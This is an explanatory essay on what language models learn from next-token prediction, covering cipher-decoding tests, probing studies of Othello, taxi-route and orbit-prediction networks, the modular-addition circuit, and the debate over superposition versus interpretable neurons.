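McCoy and colleagues use shift ciphers as their main example. A shift cipher moves each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, so "cat" becomes "dbu" with a shift of 1 and "png" with a shift of 13. Online forums use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers, Julius Caesar used 3, and 1 is the obvious choice for a textbook. Other shifts are rare on the web. Anyone who can undo shifts of 1 and 3 can undo a shift of 2, but McCoy and colleagues predicted that a language model would do worse on it. GPT-4 decoded 82% of sentences with a shift of 1, 76% with a shift of 3, and 2% with a shift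 of 2. It decoded at least half with a shift of 13, and less than 3% with any other shift.

GPT-4 may have learned a separate letter-by-letter mapping for each popular shift, but we can't tell from its answers alone. A lookup table of sentences doesn't fit these results, since the test sentences had almost certainly never appeared on the web in encoded form, and a general method for shifting letters doesn't fit them either.

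Other tasks showed the same pattern:

| Task | Common version | GPT-4 | Rare version | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form an acronym | first letters | 76% | second letters | 3% |
| Apply a formula | 9/5 × x + 32 | 33% | 7/5 × x + 31 | 0% |
| Sort words | alphabetical | 80% | reverse alphabetical | 32% |

The common formula converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. Reverse order might simply be harder, but sorting numbers is a good test of this. Web pages mention ascending and descending order about equally often, and GPT-4 scored 82% on ascending order and 80% on descending order.

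The second prediction concerns the answer. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an answer given a question is proportional to

P(question | answer) × P(answer)

which is the same product that Google's translation system used. Only one sentence encodes to a given cipher text, so the first factor should be zero for all others, and how common the answer is shouldn't matter. But a network only approximates that factor. Suppose it rates the correct sentence as a 20 times better match than a wrong one, and the wrong one is 100 times as probable in ordinary text. The wrong sentence then comes out five times as probable. McCoy and colleagues don't claim that a network calculates the two factors separately, only that its errors should look as if it did.

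GPT-4 correctly decoded 51% of ordinary sentences in a cipher that shifts each letter by 13 places, but only 13% of sentences with unlikely words in scrambled order. Many wrong answers were fluent English. With a shift of 12, GPT-4 returned "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." when the correct answer was "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning".

GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3 than with 13, although 13 is by far the most common shift in the web corpus that the researchers checked. They suspect that GPT-4's training text had a different mix of documents. Predictions from the training objective can be only as accurate as our knowledge of the training data, and GPT-4's training data is not public.

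### What remains in reasoning models

GPT-4 had to give its answers directly in most of these tests. In 2024, OpenAI released o1, which it trained with reinforcement learning to write out intermediate steps before answering. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests on a preview version of o1. On shift ciphers, it got 92% right when the answers were most probable and 47% when they were least probable, so the probability of the answer still had a large effect.

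The advantage of common tasks had mostly disappeared, but it returned when the researchers made the tasks harder. For instance, when all the words began with "i", o1 again sorted them more accurately in alphabetical order than in reverse. It also used far more tokens on some rare tasks than on common ones, even where its accuracy was the same. It formed acronyms almost perfectly from either first or second letters, but needed many more tokens for the second letters.

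Later results suggest that the task effect has shrunk further. *Strategy-Induct* (Chen, Huang and Chen, 2026), a study of prompt writing, tested models on all 25 shifts. With a simple instruction to reason step by step, Llama 3.1 405B decoded 44% of words and GPT-4o 80%. OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model from early 2025, reached 98.4% at its highest setting. It made only ten errors in 625 words, which leaves little room for a gap between common and rare shifts. However, the test used single seven-letter words, all from the most probable group, so it can't show whether models are still less accurate when the answer is unlikely.

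Individual trials in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) hint that they do. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 decoded a message correctly but repeatedly questioned its answer because it "does not make sense in English". R1 then failed to encode a message, despite correct intermediate steps. All the models in these tests are from early 2025 or before, and newer models may show much less of the effect.

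### Contexts without a count

Neither approach fully predicts how a network will handle a new context. Dropping enough tokens from the context, or replacing enough of them with wildcards, always produces a pattern that occurs in the training text. But different patterns give different predictions, and the counts don't determine which one a network will follow. The objective implies that rare shifts should be harder than common ones, but it doesn't determine whether a network will respond to a rare shift with a fluent guess, as GPT-4 did, or work it out letter by letter.

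Nguyen found a similar problem even with contexts that did occur in the training text. He trained the TinyStories network five times, with the same architecture, loss and stories but a different story order each time, and compared the networks' predictions on about 6,000 seven-token contexts. The networks mostly agreed on common contexts. On rare ones, they sometimes agreed and sometimes differed widely. When they agreed, a simple count rule usually fitted their predictions well.

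## Controlled experiments: what small networks compute when trained to predict

Researchers can generate training sequences from rules they chose themselves, such as those of a board game, a street map or addition. They can then train a small network to predict the next token and compare its activations with quantities they can calculate exactly. Nguyen could not check which of his networks was right when they disagreed about a rare context, because there is no formula for how a children's story continues.

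### Othello from move lists

Othello is a two-player game, black against white, on an 8 × 8 board. Each new disc must trap one or more opposing discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of the same colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. A list of moves shows which squares are full, but you have to work through all the flips to find the discs' current colours.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million such lists of random legal moves. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square that is empty at the start, and nothing in the data indicated that the squares form a grid or that discs have colours. On new games, the network's most probable next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorised games can't explain this, because another copy, trained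 on games using only three of the four possible opening moves, still had an error rate of 0.02%.

To find out whether the network represented the board, the researchers used probes. A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict some property from a network's activations while the network stays fixed. The probe received the residual stream vector after a move and had to classify a given square as black, white or empty. Always answering "empty" is right 53% of the time, and even an untrained network's activations carry some information about the moves, so the right comparison for the trained network is an untrained one. The table shows the lowest error rate in any layer.

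| Probe | Untrained network | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Linear (one weighted sum per answer) | 26.7% | 20.4% |
| Two-layer network | 25.4% | 1.7% |

A two-layer probe can do some computation of its own, but it did badly on the untrained network, so training must have added most of what the probe needed.

The linear probe's failure depended on the labels. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, relabelled each disc as "mine" or "yours" from the current player's point of view. On the same network, the accuracy of linear probes rose from about 75% to 99.6%. The new labels suit the task because they make the rule for legal moves identical for both players. To recover a disc's colour, a probe would have to combine the new label with whose turn it is. A disc is black if it is "mine" on black's turn or "yours"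 on white's turn, and a linear probe can't express that condition because it only computes a weighted sum.

### Changing the board inside the network

A probe can find information that the network never uses. Li and colleagues therefore changed the activations until the probe gave a different colour for one square, and let the network finish its prediction. They then compared its top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting each illegal move and each missing legal one as an error. Changing the activations reduced the average number of errors per case from 2.68 to 0.12. The method worked just as well for boards that no legal game can reach, where the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06, so the network can't have been looking up stored positions.

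Those edits took several rounds of gradient descent, but Nanda and colleagues got 0.10 errors by adding the probe's own direction for "mine" or "yours" to the residual stream. This is strong evidence that the network uses the board to choose moves, but it doesn't always seem to need the whole board. From about move 30, the correct legal moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board. Late in a game, most of the empty squares are legal moves, so a simpler rule about empty squares and their neighbours may be enough. Editing the board still changed the predictions in late positions, and Nanda and colleagues suspect that several mechanisms operate at once.

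Later work has mostly supported the basic finding. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven kinds of language model on Othello and reported up to 99% accuracy in matching their internal features to the board without labelled examples. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tests the probes against a baseline that is tougher than an untrained network. This tougher baseline predicts the state of each square from a summary of the moves, such as who played there and how long ago, without computing any flips. The paper concludes that the case for an internal board is strongest with the "mine" and "yours" labels.

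### Tracking a state that stays uncertain

In Othello, the moves determine the board completely. Most text is less informative. The first lines of a story may fit several plots, and a good predictor has to judge how likely each one is. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) studied this with hidden Markov processes. Such a process has a few internal states. At each step it produces a token and either moves to another state or stays in the same one, with fixed probabilities. An observer sees only the tokens.

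One of Shai and colleagues' examples repeats a cycle of three steps: a 0, a 1, and a random digit. An observer who joins at an unknown point starts with a probability of 1/3 for each step. The first token is the fixed 0 with probability 1/3, and a random digit that comes out as 0 with probability 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. If the observer sees a 0, dividing these by their total of 1/2 gives 2/3 and 1/3. The next step is therefore the fixed 1 with probability 2/3 and the fixed 0 with probability 1/3. In this process, called Bayesian updating, the observer multiplies the probability of each step by the probability that it would produce the observed token, moves each result to the step that follows, and rescales so that the total is 1. Shai and colleagues call the resulting list of probabilities a belief state.

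| Tokens so far | Fixed 0 is next | Fixed 1 is next | Random digit is next | P(next token is 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 01 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 10 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

After both "01" and "10", the next token is equally likely to be 0 or 1. But the token after that is certain to be 0 in the first case and has only a 1/4 chance of being 0 in the second. A network that treated the two contexts as the same would predict the next token just as well, but would do worse on the one after it. So training only on next-token prediction can favour keeping information that helps predict later tokens.

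Three probabilities that add up to 1 can be drawn as a point in a triangle, with a corner for each state. For a process called Mess3, which has three states and three tokens, the points for all possible contexts form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. No n-gram table gives exactly the right probabilities for Mess3, because extending the context always changes them slightly.

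Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on Mess3 sequences. For each context, they calculated the correct belief state b and recorded the vector a of 64 numbers in the last layer of the residual stream. Linear regression then found the matrix W and vector c that brought

W × a + c

as close as possible to b, with the same W and c for every context. When they plotted the results, the predicted fractal appeared.

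When the researchers fitted the regression to 20% of the data, it still gave the right pattern for the other 80%. When they shuffled the belief states among the contexts, all the points collapsed to the middle of the triangle. These results suggest that the regression did not produce the pattern merely because it had 64 inputs to fit with. The match also improved gradually during training.

The Mess3 result could still mean that the network represents only next-token probabilities, since different beliefs there lead to different predictions. The researchers therefore used a second process, which produces two random digits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 otherwise. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same probabilities for the next token. Distances between the network's representations matched distances between belief states well (R² = 0.95) and distances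 between next-token predictions poorly (R² = 0.31). The full pattern appeared only when the regression used the vectors from all layers together.

Unlike the Othello experiment, this one did not show that the network uses its internal representation to make predictions, because Shai and colleagues didn't change the belief states inside it. Their processes had at most five states and three tokens. They also cite a hand-built transformer that predicts the second process perfectly without representing its belief states linearly, so a low loss does not require this geometry, even though training produced it.

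### Addition on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, went further and worked out the whole procedure of a small network. Its task was addition modulo 113, in which the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. For example, 100 + 20 gives 7. The input was two numbers and an equals sign, and the network had to predict the next token. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions, and it trained on 30% of them. It first learned only the training questions. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the other 70% rose to nearly 100%. (Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking.)

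The network places the numbers around a circle, like the hours on a clock. Adding two numbers means adding two angles, and going past 113 means going past the top of the circle. For an angle step w = 2πk/113, where k is a whole number called the frequency, it works as follows:

- The embedding turns a and b into cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
- The attention and feed-forward layers combine them using two identities from school trigonometry:

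cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

- The output layer gives each possible answer c a score of

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct remainder.

With a modulus of 7, we can do the calculation by hand for 5 + 4, which should give 2. With k = 1, each step around the circle is 360°/7, or 51.4°. The cosine and sine are −0.22 and −0.97 for 5, and −0.90 and −0.43 for 4. The first identity gives 0.20 − 0.42 = −0.22, and the second gives 0.88 + 0.10 = 0.97 (from unrounded values). These are the cosine and sine for 2. The first row of scores below is calculated from them, and the second row repeats the calculation with k = 2.

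| Candidate answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score with k = 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Score with k = 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Sum | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

The second frequency increases the correct answer's lead from 0.38 to 1.60. Adding frequencies matters much more with 113 numbers, because at k = 1 an answer that is off by one would score 0.998, compared with 1 for the correct answer. The network used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five counted equally, the correct answer would score 5 and an answer off by one would score about −2.

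Nanda and colleagues tested this account. The matrix that turns neuron activations into scores consists almost entirely of ten patterns, a sine and a cosine for each of five frequencies, and the remainder is less than 0.55% by size. When they replaced 433 of the 512 neurons with formulas made of sines and cosines at a single frequency, the loss rose by 3% and the accuracy didn't change. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores made the network clearly worse, while removing everything except those frequencies lowered the loss by 70%. Removing the ten patterns from the neuron activations raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 that results from giving all 113 answers the same probability.

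The training objective doesn't refer to sines, cosines or circles. The numbers 0 to 112 were 113 unrelated tokens, and gradient descent found the circle because it helps produce the right answers. Although this network had one layer and did one task, analysing it took a lot of work by hand, and arithmetic in large language models is harder to analyse.

### Taxi routes without a proper map

In contrast to these three cases, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* that transformers trained on many sequences seemed not to recover the process behind them. The sequences were routes through Manhattan, each written as a starting point, a destination and a list of directions such as "N" or "SW". The true map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. One set of routes used the shortest paths, another used shortest paths with slightly altered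 street lengths, and a third used random walks.

All three networks nearly always predicted a legal turn, and linear probes found the current intersection in more than 90% of cases. But predicting a legal move can be very easy. Vafa and colleagues give the example of Connect-4 played until the board is full, on a board whose seven columns each have room for 1,000 discs. A program that picks a column at random, without keeping track of the board, would make legal moves in more than 99% of positions.

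They therefore tested longer continuations. If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, every continuation that is legal after one is legal after the other. The third column below measures how well the networks followed this rule, where 1 is a perfect score. The researchers also forced random detours by sometimes replacing a network's predicted turn with another legal one.

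| Training routes | Valid rides, no detours | Same continuations | Valid rides, 1% detours | Valid rides, 75% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 99% | 0.10 | 69% | 0% |
| Altered shortest paths | 96% | 0.05 | 52% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 0.50 | 99% | 74% |

Finally, they tried to draw the map implied by the routes that the random-walk network generated. The map had streets at impossible angles and flyovers across other streets. Random errors alone do not explain this, because when the researchers inserted errors into correct routes at the same rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one. They concluded that the networks were very far from recovering the map of Manhattan.

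### A good map and a poor sense of place

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, dispute this for the random-walk network. They argue that a network with a correct map would also produce strange routes if it sometimes tracked its position incorrectly. To test this, they averaged the residual stream over many visits to each intersection and subtracted the overall average, which gave one vector per intersection. With these vectors, they could identify 99.6% of intersections with at least 90% accuracy. A set of linear probes also predicted which intersection comes next for 89.2% of legal moves.

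They then edited the taxi's position by subtracting the vector for its actual intersection and adding the vector for another. In each test, both intersections were one move from the destination but required different moves. The network chose the correct move for the new position in 93% of 200 cases, compared with 8% when the researchers used vectors for random intersections and none without the edit.

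Beckmann and colleagues trace the illegal turns to overlap between the vectors, since the network has to fit more than 4,500 intersections into a stream of 1,600 numbers. The trouble mostly starts late in a ride, if the taxi is still far from its destination, which rarely happened in training. The signal for the correct intersection becomes weak, the signal for another one can take over, and the network may then make a turn that is legal only there. When the researchers added the correct vector again after every move, results improved on all three of their versions of the earlier tests:

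| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Rides without an illegal turn | 91.5% | 97.3% |
| Successful rides with forced detours | 63.1% | 71.9% |
| Same continuations from the same place | 0.524 | 0.691 |

This supports their explanation, but more than a quarter of the detour rides still failed. Either losing track of the position at that point in the computation is only part of the problem, or the correction was too crude to fix it.

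The reply also doesn't show a full map in the other two networks. By the same measure, Beckmann and colleagues could identify only 12.7% of intersections in the network trained on shortest paths and 17.1% in the one trained on altered shortest paths. The earlier probes probably did better because their scores were averaged over rides, which gives busy intersections more weight. Both networks did represent the direction from the taxi to its destination, which the researchers call a goal compass. A compass and a partial map seem to be enough for ordinary rides, but they fail after a few detours.

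### Orbits without Newton's law

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked a related question about physics in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses in the 17th century, and Isaac Newton later explained them with a law of gravity that also applies to many other problems. The researchers simulated planets in 10 million solar systems and trained a 109-million-parameter transformer to predict their positions. Its predictions were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999 on new systems.

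They then trained the network further to output the gravitational force on a planet. If it already used Newton's law to predict positions, it should have needed only a few examples to do this well, but its force predictions were poor. The researchers used a program to search for a formula that matched the network's forces in 10,000 solar systems, and repeated the search on five separate samples. The true law makes the force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. One sample gave cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't depend on the distance, and each of the others gave a different formula. The same search found Newton's law every time when applied to a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

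The force test is one case of a more general test, in which the researchers give a trained network small sets of made-up labels that depend only on the true state and check whether it extends them to new inputs in a way that fits that state. For Othello, they gave each board a random label of 0 or 1. If two games lead to the same board, the network should give both the same label. On this measure, a transformer trained on Othello scored 0.703 and an untrained one scored 0.708. The trained network was also worse at giving different boards different labels.

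This is compatible with probes reading the board with 99.6% accuracy, because the two tests measure different things. A probe learns from thousands of games where the network represents each square, while the labelling test shows which information a network relies on when it learns something new from little data. Vafa and colleagues found that networks tended to treat boards with the same legal moves alike, even when the discs were different. When they trained a network to reconstruct the board, the boards it got wrong often still had the correct legal moves. This shortcut is reasonable for a network trained only to predict legal moves.

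The orbit result has a similar explanation. A network can predict a planet's future positions from an ellipse without calculating any force, so it can reach a very low loss without using Newton's law. *From Kepler to Newton*, a reply from February 2026, supports this explanation. It reports that networks with a long context learned a Keplerian model based on the shape of the whole orbit, while those with a short context learned a Newtonian one based on local forces. It also found that the original set-up didn't give the network a full map of space, because Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and the network had to learn which bins were next to each other. With three changes to the design, the reply's networks could learn Newton's model. The original result is therefore evidence about one training set-up and doesn't show that transformers can't learn the law.

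### When the loss can't tell them apart

The loss can stay almost flat while a network changes its method, as it did in the addition network. Nanda and colleagues measured how much the network's answers to the training questions depended on the five frequencies. That dependence grew steadily between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, as the network moved from memorised answers to the circular method. Over the same period, the ordinary loss hardly changed on either the training questions or new ones. The loss on new questions dropped only later, when the network shed its memorised answers.

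Memorising the training questions gives as low a prediction loss on them as the circular method does. Weight decay, a part of the training procedure that keeps shrinking the weights, favoured the circular method because that method needs smaller weights than memorisation. Without weight decay or something with a similar effect, the networks never generalised.

Even networks that generalise don't all use the same method. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) describes an earlier finding that transformers learn modular addition with one of two procedures, the "clock" (the method Nanda and colleagues found) or the "pizza". *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) adds that one network can contain several such procedures in parallel.

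Whether a network tracks the hidden state or finds a shortcut seems to depend a lot on its training data. Random walks cover much of the map that shortest paths leave unused, so a network needs most of the map to predict them. Vafa and colleagues found the same difference in Othello in 2024. A network trained on random games gave consistent predictions for different games that led to the same board. One trained on championship games mostly failed to do so, although it also did well on the standard tests. The championship set was far smaller, however, so the kind of game may not be the only reason.

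The 2024 study also tested large language models on small seating puzzles, with three people and three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues determined the arrangement. But when two different sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it often gave different answers about which further clues were allowed, and scored only 0.21 out of 1 for consistency. Because the test used only GPT-4's answers, it can't distinguish a model that never represented the possible arrangements from one that represented them correctly and then lost track of them, as the taxi network did with its map.

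## Neuron studies: what single units respond to

The researchers who probed the Othello and taxi networks knew the board and the map, so they knew what to look for. Nobody has a full list of the things a model trained on trillions of tokens of ordinary text might represent. Many researchers have therefore started by picking a single neuron and trying to work out what it responds to.

### Giving a neuron a label

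A neuron has one activation per token, which makes it easy to record. The usual method has three steps:

- Run the network on a large amount of text and collect the passages where the neuron's activation is highest.
- Look for what these passages have in common and write it down as a label, such as "dogs".
- Use the label to predict the neuron's activations on other passages, and compare the predictions with the real activations.

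Without the last step, the label is only a guess based on a few extreme cases.

In 2023, Steven Bills, Nick Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI automated all three steps. GPT-4 read passages marked with a neuron's activations and proposed a label. Then, given only this label, GPT-4 predicted the activation at every token of other passages. The neuron's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations, where 1 is a perfect match.

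Suppose a neuron's activations on "The dog chased a wolf home" are 0, 8, 0, 0, 6, 0. Given the label "dogs", GPT-4 might predict 0, 10, 0, 0, 0, 0, which scores 0.76. Given "dogs and wolves", it might predict 0, 10, 0, 0, 10, 0, which scores 0.99. So a label can score fairly well and still miss something the neuron clearly responds to.

The OpenAI team applied this to GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that the model has 307,200 neurons and that Cammarata interpreted only 1.7% of them, or about 5,200. A neuron counted as interpreted if its label scored above 0.7, the level at which a label accounts for roughly half of the variation in activations. A neuron with a low score may still have a simple description, because GPT-4 may have overlooked the pattern or guessed badly from a good label.

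### Cats, cars and Korean text

In 2020, Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues published *Zoom In*, a study of image-recognition networks. According to *a technical primer on mechanistic interpretability*, they proposed that networks are made of features, which correspond to directions in activation space, and that weights connect these features into circuits. Some neurons, such as those that respond to curves, seemed to fit this description well.

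Some neurons respond to several things that seem unrelated, and researchers call them polysemantic. One neuron in InceptionV1, a Google model from 2014, responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars.

Language models also have neurons that respond to several unrelated things. Longterm Wiki reproduces an example from Anthropic, in which one neuron in a small model was active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (messages a browser sends to a website) and Korean text. In Anthropic's 2023 study *Towards Monosemanticity*, a rater scored the neurons of a one-layer model for interpretability on a scale up to 14, and the median neuron got 0. If a neuron responds to four different things, you can't tell from its activation alone which of them is in the text.

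### Superposition

The leading explanation was that networks need to represent more features than they have neurons. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic studied the hypothesis that a network represents each feature as its own direction in activation space. Because these directions can overlap, the network can represent more features than it has dimensions, which they called superposition.

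They tested the idea on a tiny network that has to squeeze a list of n feature values, x, into a shorter list of m numbers, h, and then restore the original:

h = W x

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀ h + b)

The matrix W has one column for each feature, and that column is the feature's direction. Wᵀ contains the same directions written as rows, so Wᵀh measures how far h points along each one. The network then adds a constant from b to each reading, and ReLU replaces negative results with zero. The loss is the average over all inputs of

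I₁(x₁ − x′₁)² + I₂(x₂ − x′₂)² + … + Iₙ(xₙ − x′ₙ)²

where each I is a fixed number that says how important that feature is. Each feature is absent (zero) with a probability S, called the sparsity, and otherwise has a random value between 0 and 1.

With five features and two hidden numbers, the network stored more features when each was absent more often. When every feature was always present, it stored the two most important at right angles and did not store the other three. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, spaced like the corners of a pentagon.

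Neighbouring corners of a pentagon are 72° apart, so the overlap between neighbouring directions is cos 72° ≈ 0.31. For corners that aren't neighbours, it is cos 144° ≈ −0.81. If only feature 1 is present, with a value of 1, the five readings are

1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31

ReLU removes the negative readings, but the two readings of 0.31 remain as false signals, which the paper calls interference. The constants in b can remove them. If each vector is about 1.2 long instead of 1, the readings become 1.45, 0.45, −1.17, −1.17 and 0.45. Subtracting 0.45 from each and then applying ReLU gives 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, which is exactly right. A weaker feature comes back too weak, though, so a value of 0.5 would return as 0.28.

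Two features present at once cause a bigger problem. If features 1 and 3 are both present, each lowers the other's reading to 1.45 − 1.17 − 0.45 = −0.17, which ReLU turns into zero. Feature 2, which lies between them, gets 0.45 + 0.45 − 0.45 = 0.45. The output is therefore zero for both features that are present and positive for one that is absent. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, an explainer on this research, has a similar example in which a network misidentifies a dog and a heart together as an apple.

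The arrangement therefore pays off only if features rarely occur together. With five independent features, the chances are:

| Chance that each feature is present | Exactly one present | Two or more present |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16% | 81% |
| 10% | 33% | 8% |
| 1% | 5% | 0.1% |

As features become rarer, the chance that two occur together falls much faster than the chance of either one. Many properties of text are rare. Few passages contain Korean, few contain HTTP requests, and hardly any contain both, so a network would lose little by using the same neuron for both.

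The table below lists the two hidden numbers for each feature of the pentagon, using vectors of length 1. If each hidden number is the activation of one neuron, both neurons are polysemantic.

| Feature present | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| 3 | −0.81 | 0.59 |
| 4 | −0.81 | −0.59 |
| 5 | 0.31 | −0.95 |

An activation of 0.31 in neuron A could come from feature 2, from feature 5, or from a weak feature 1. To tell them apart, you need the activations of both neurons and the five feature directions. Rotating the whole pentagon would change every number in the table but not the loss, just as rotating word vectors doesn't change their scores. The loss stays the same partly because the toy model has no ReLU on its hidden numbers. A transformer's feed-forward layer applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, so rotating the activations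 would change what the network computes. This makes features in a real network more likely to line up with single neurons.

### Room for billions of directions

Five features in two dimensions are already crowded, but high-dimensional spaces have far more room. If you pick two directions at random in d dimensions, their overlap is typically about 1/√d, which is 0.1 in 100 dimensions and 0.01 in 10,000. Large overlaps are very unlikely. The probability that the overlap is larger than ε, in either direction, is at most about

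2 × e^(−dε²/2)

N random directions in d dimensions form about N²/2 pairs. As long as N is below e^(dε²/4), the expected number of pairs that overlap by more than ε is less than one, so some set of N directions has no such pair. In 10,000 dimensions, only 10,000 directions can be at exact right angles to one another, but an overlap limit of 0.1 allows e²⁵, or about 72 billion, all between 84° and 96° apart.

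Small overlaps still add up. In 10,000 dimensions, 100 active features with random directions produce interference of about √100 × 0.01 = 0.1 on any other feature's reading. With 10,000 active features, the interference would be about 1, as strong as a real signal. So even a very large network could use all this room only if few of its features were active at once.

If large language models worked like this, each neuron could have a small part in an enormous number of features, and what those features had in common would tell you almost nothing. This is why much of the field moved from neurons to sparse autoencoders, separate networks trained to rewrite activations as sums of directions from a learned dictionary. But the toy model shows only that a network can use superposition when its designers give it more sparse features than dimensions. It doesn't show whether language models do the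 same with text.

### One V-shape neuron

Cammarata helped write *Zoom In* and started the labelling project at OpenAI. He now thinks that the field, including himself, misread the evidence. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from 15 October 2026, he argues that superposition was the wrong explanation and that people can already understand most neurons in modern models. He calls this a working hypothesis. His employer, Goodfire, is an interpretability company, so it has a commercial interest in networks being readable. It was valued at $1.25 billion in February, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*.

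In the essay, Cammarata looks again at images he has seen hundreds of times and concludes that the neuron for cats and cars detects V shapes, such as the pointed face of a cat or the front of a car seen at an angle. It also responds to foxes' faces, V-shaped flames and the corner of a pool table, while round shapes lower its activation. According to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, he revised the essay on 30 October to say that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which have the V in common.

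Any two things have something in common if the label is broad enough, so finding a shared label after the fact is weak evidence. Nguyen's n-gram rules had the same weakness, because he picked the best one after seeing the network's output. But we can use the V-shape label to predict how the neuron will respond to new images, and at least some of those predictions hold. For instance, the neuron doesn't respond to a Dobermann's face or a snail's shell, although a Dobermann is at least as similar to a cat as a pool table is.

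Cammarata also offers another explanation for apparently mixed neurons, which he calls recursive generalisation. During training, a neuron branches out from its first meaning to related ones. In his example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" at all. Superposition would instead group things that rarely occur together, whether or not they're related. Someone who sees only the finished neuron might find "iy" and "do it yourself" just as puzzling as cats and cars, but researchers can tell the two explanations apart by looking at how the neuron changed during training. Cammarata did this with InceptionV1's original design, following the least legible neurons he could find, and says they all branched out to related meanings.

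I think Cammarata's experiments with network size are more persuasive than the story of any single neuron. The last layer of the original InceptionV1 had almost no interpretable neurons, which he blames on a design that made the later layers overflow. After changing the architecture in ways that later networks also use, while keeping the model size and training data the same, he counts 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer as easily interpretable. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. He reports that neurons in the small versions covered broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, which larger versions split into specific cars. This is evidence against the idea that networks pack unrelated things together when they run out of neurons, because the small versions should then have had the most mixed neurons.

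But these are his own judgements of what counts as interpretable, and an image classifier has far fewer things to represent than a language model.

### Two poles per neuron

Cammarata's main evidence for language models is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. He estimates that about 90% of its neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) explains that a pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative.

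The neurons of the original transformer never had negative outputs, so they had only one pole. Many newer models use a design called SwiGLU, in which each neuron computes two weighted sums of the residual stream, a gate g and a second value u, and multiplies them after passing the gate through a function called SiLU:

activation = SiLU(g) × u, where SiLU(g) = g / (1 + e^(−g))

When g is strongly negative, SiLU(g) is close to zero, and so is the neuron's activation. When g is 3, SiLU(g) is about 2.86, so the activation is about 5.7 if u is 2 and −5.7 if u is −2. The neuron multiplies a fixed vector by its activation and adds the result to the residual stream. Positive and negative activations therefore have opposite effects, and different inputs can produce them.

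Counting poles is reasonable for such neurons, but it makes the result look better than counting whole neurons. A neuron with a different job at each pole has two jobs but counts as two clean poles. If 90% of poles have one main job and a neuron's two poles are independent, only 81% of neurons have one main job at each pole.

### Why 1.7% and 90% aren't comparable

The jump from 1.7% to 90% attracted a lot of attention, but *I Can See Everything*, a review of the debate, points out that the two numbers come from different measurements. Cammarata has also checked a random sample of 500 neurons in GPT-2 XL, the model OpenAI labelled in 2023.

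| Audit | Model | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | GPT-2 XL | neurons whose label had a score above 0.7 | 1.7% |
| Cammarata, 2026 | GPT-2 XL | neurons with one main meaning | about 70% |
| Cammarata, 2026 | Qwen3-32B | poles with one main job | about 90% |

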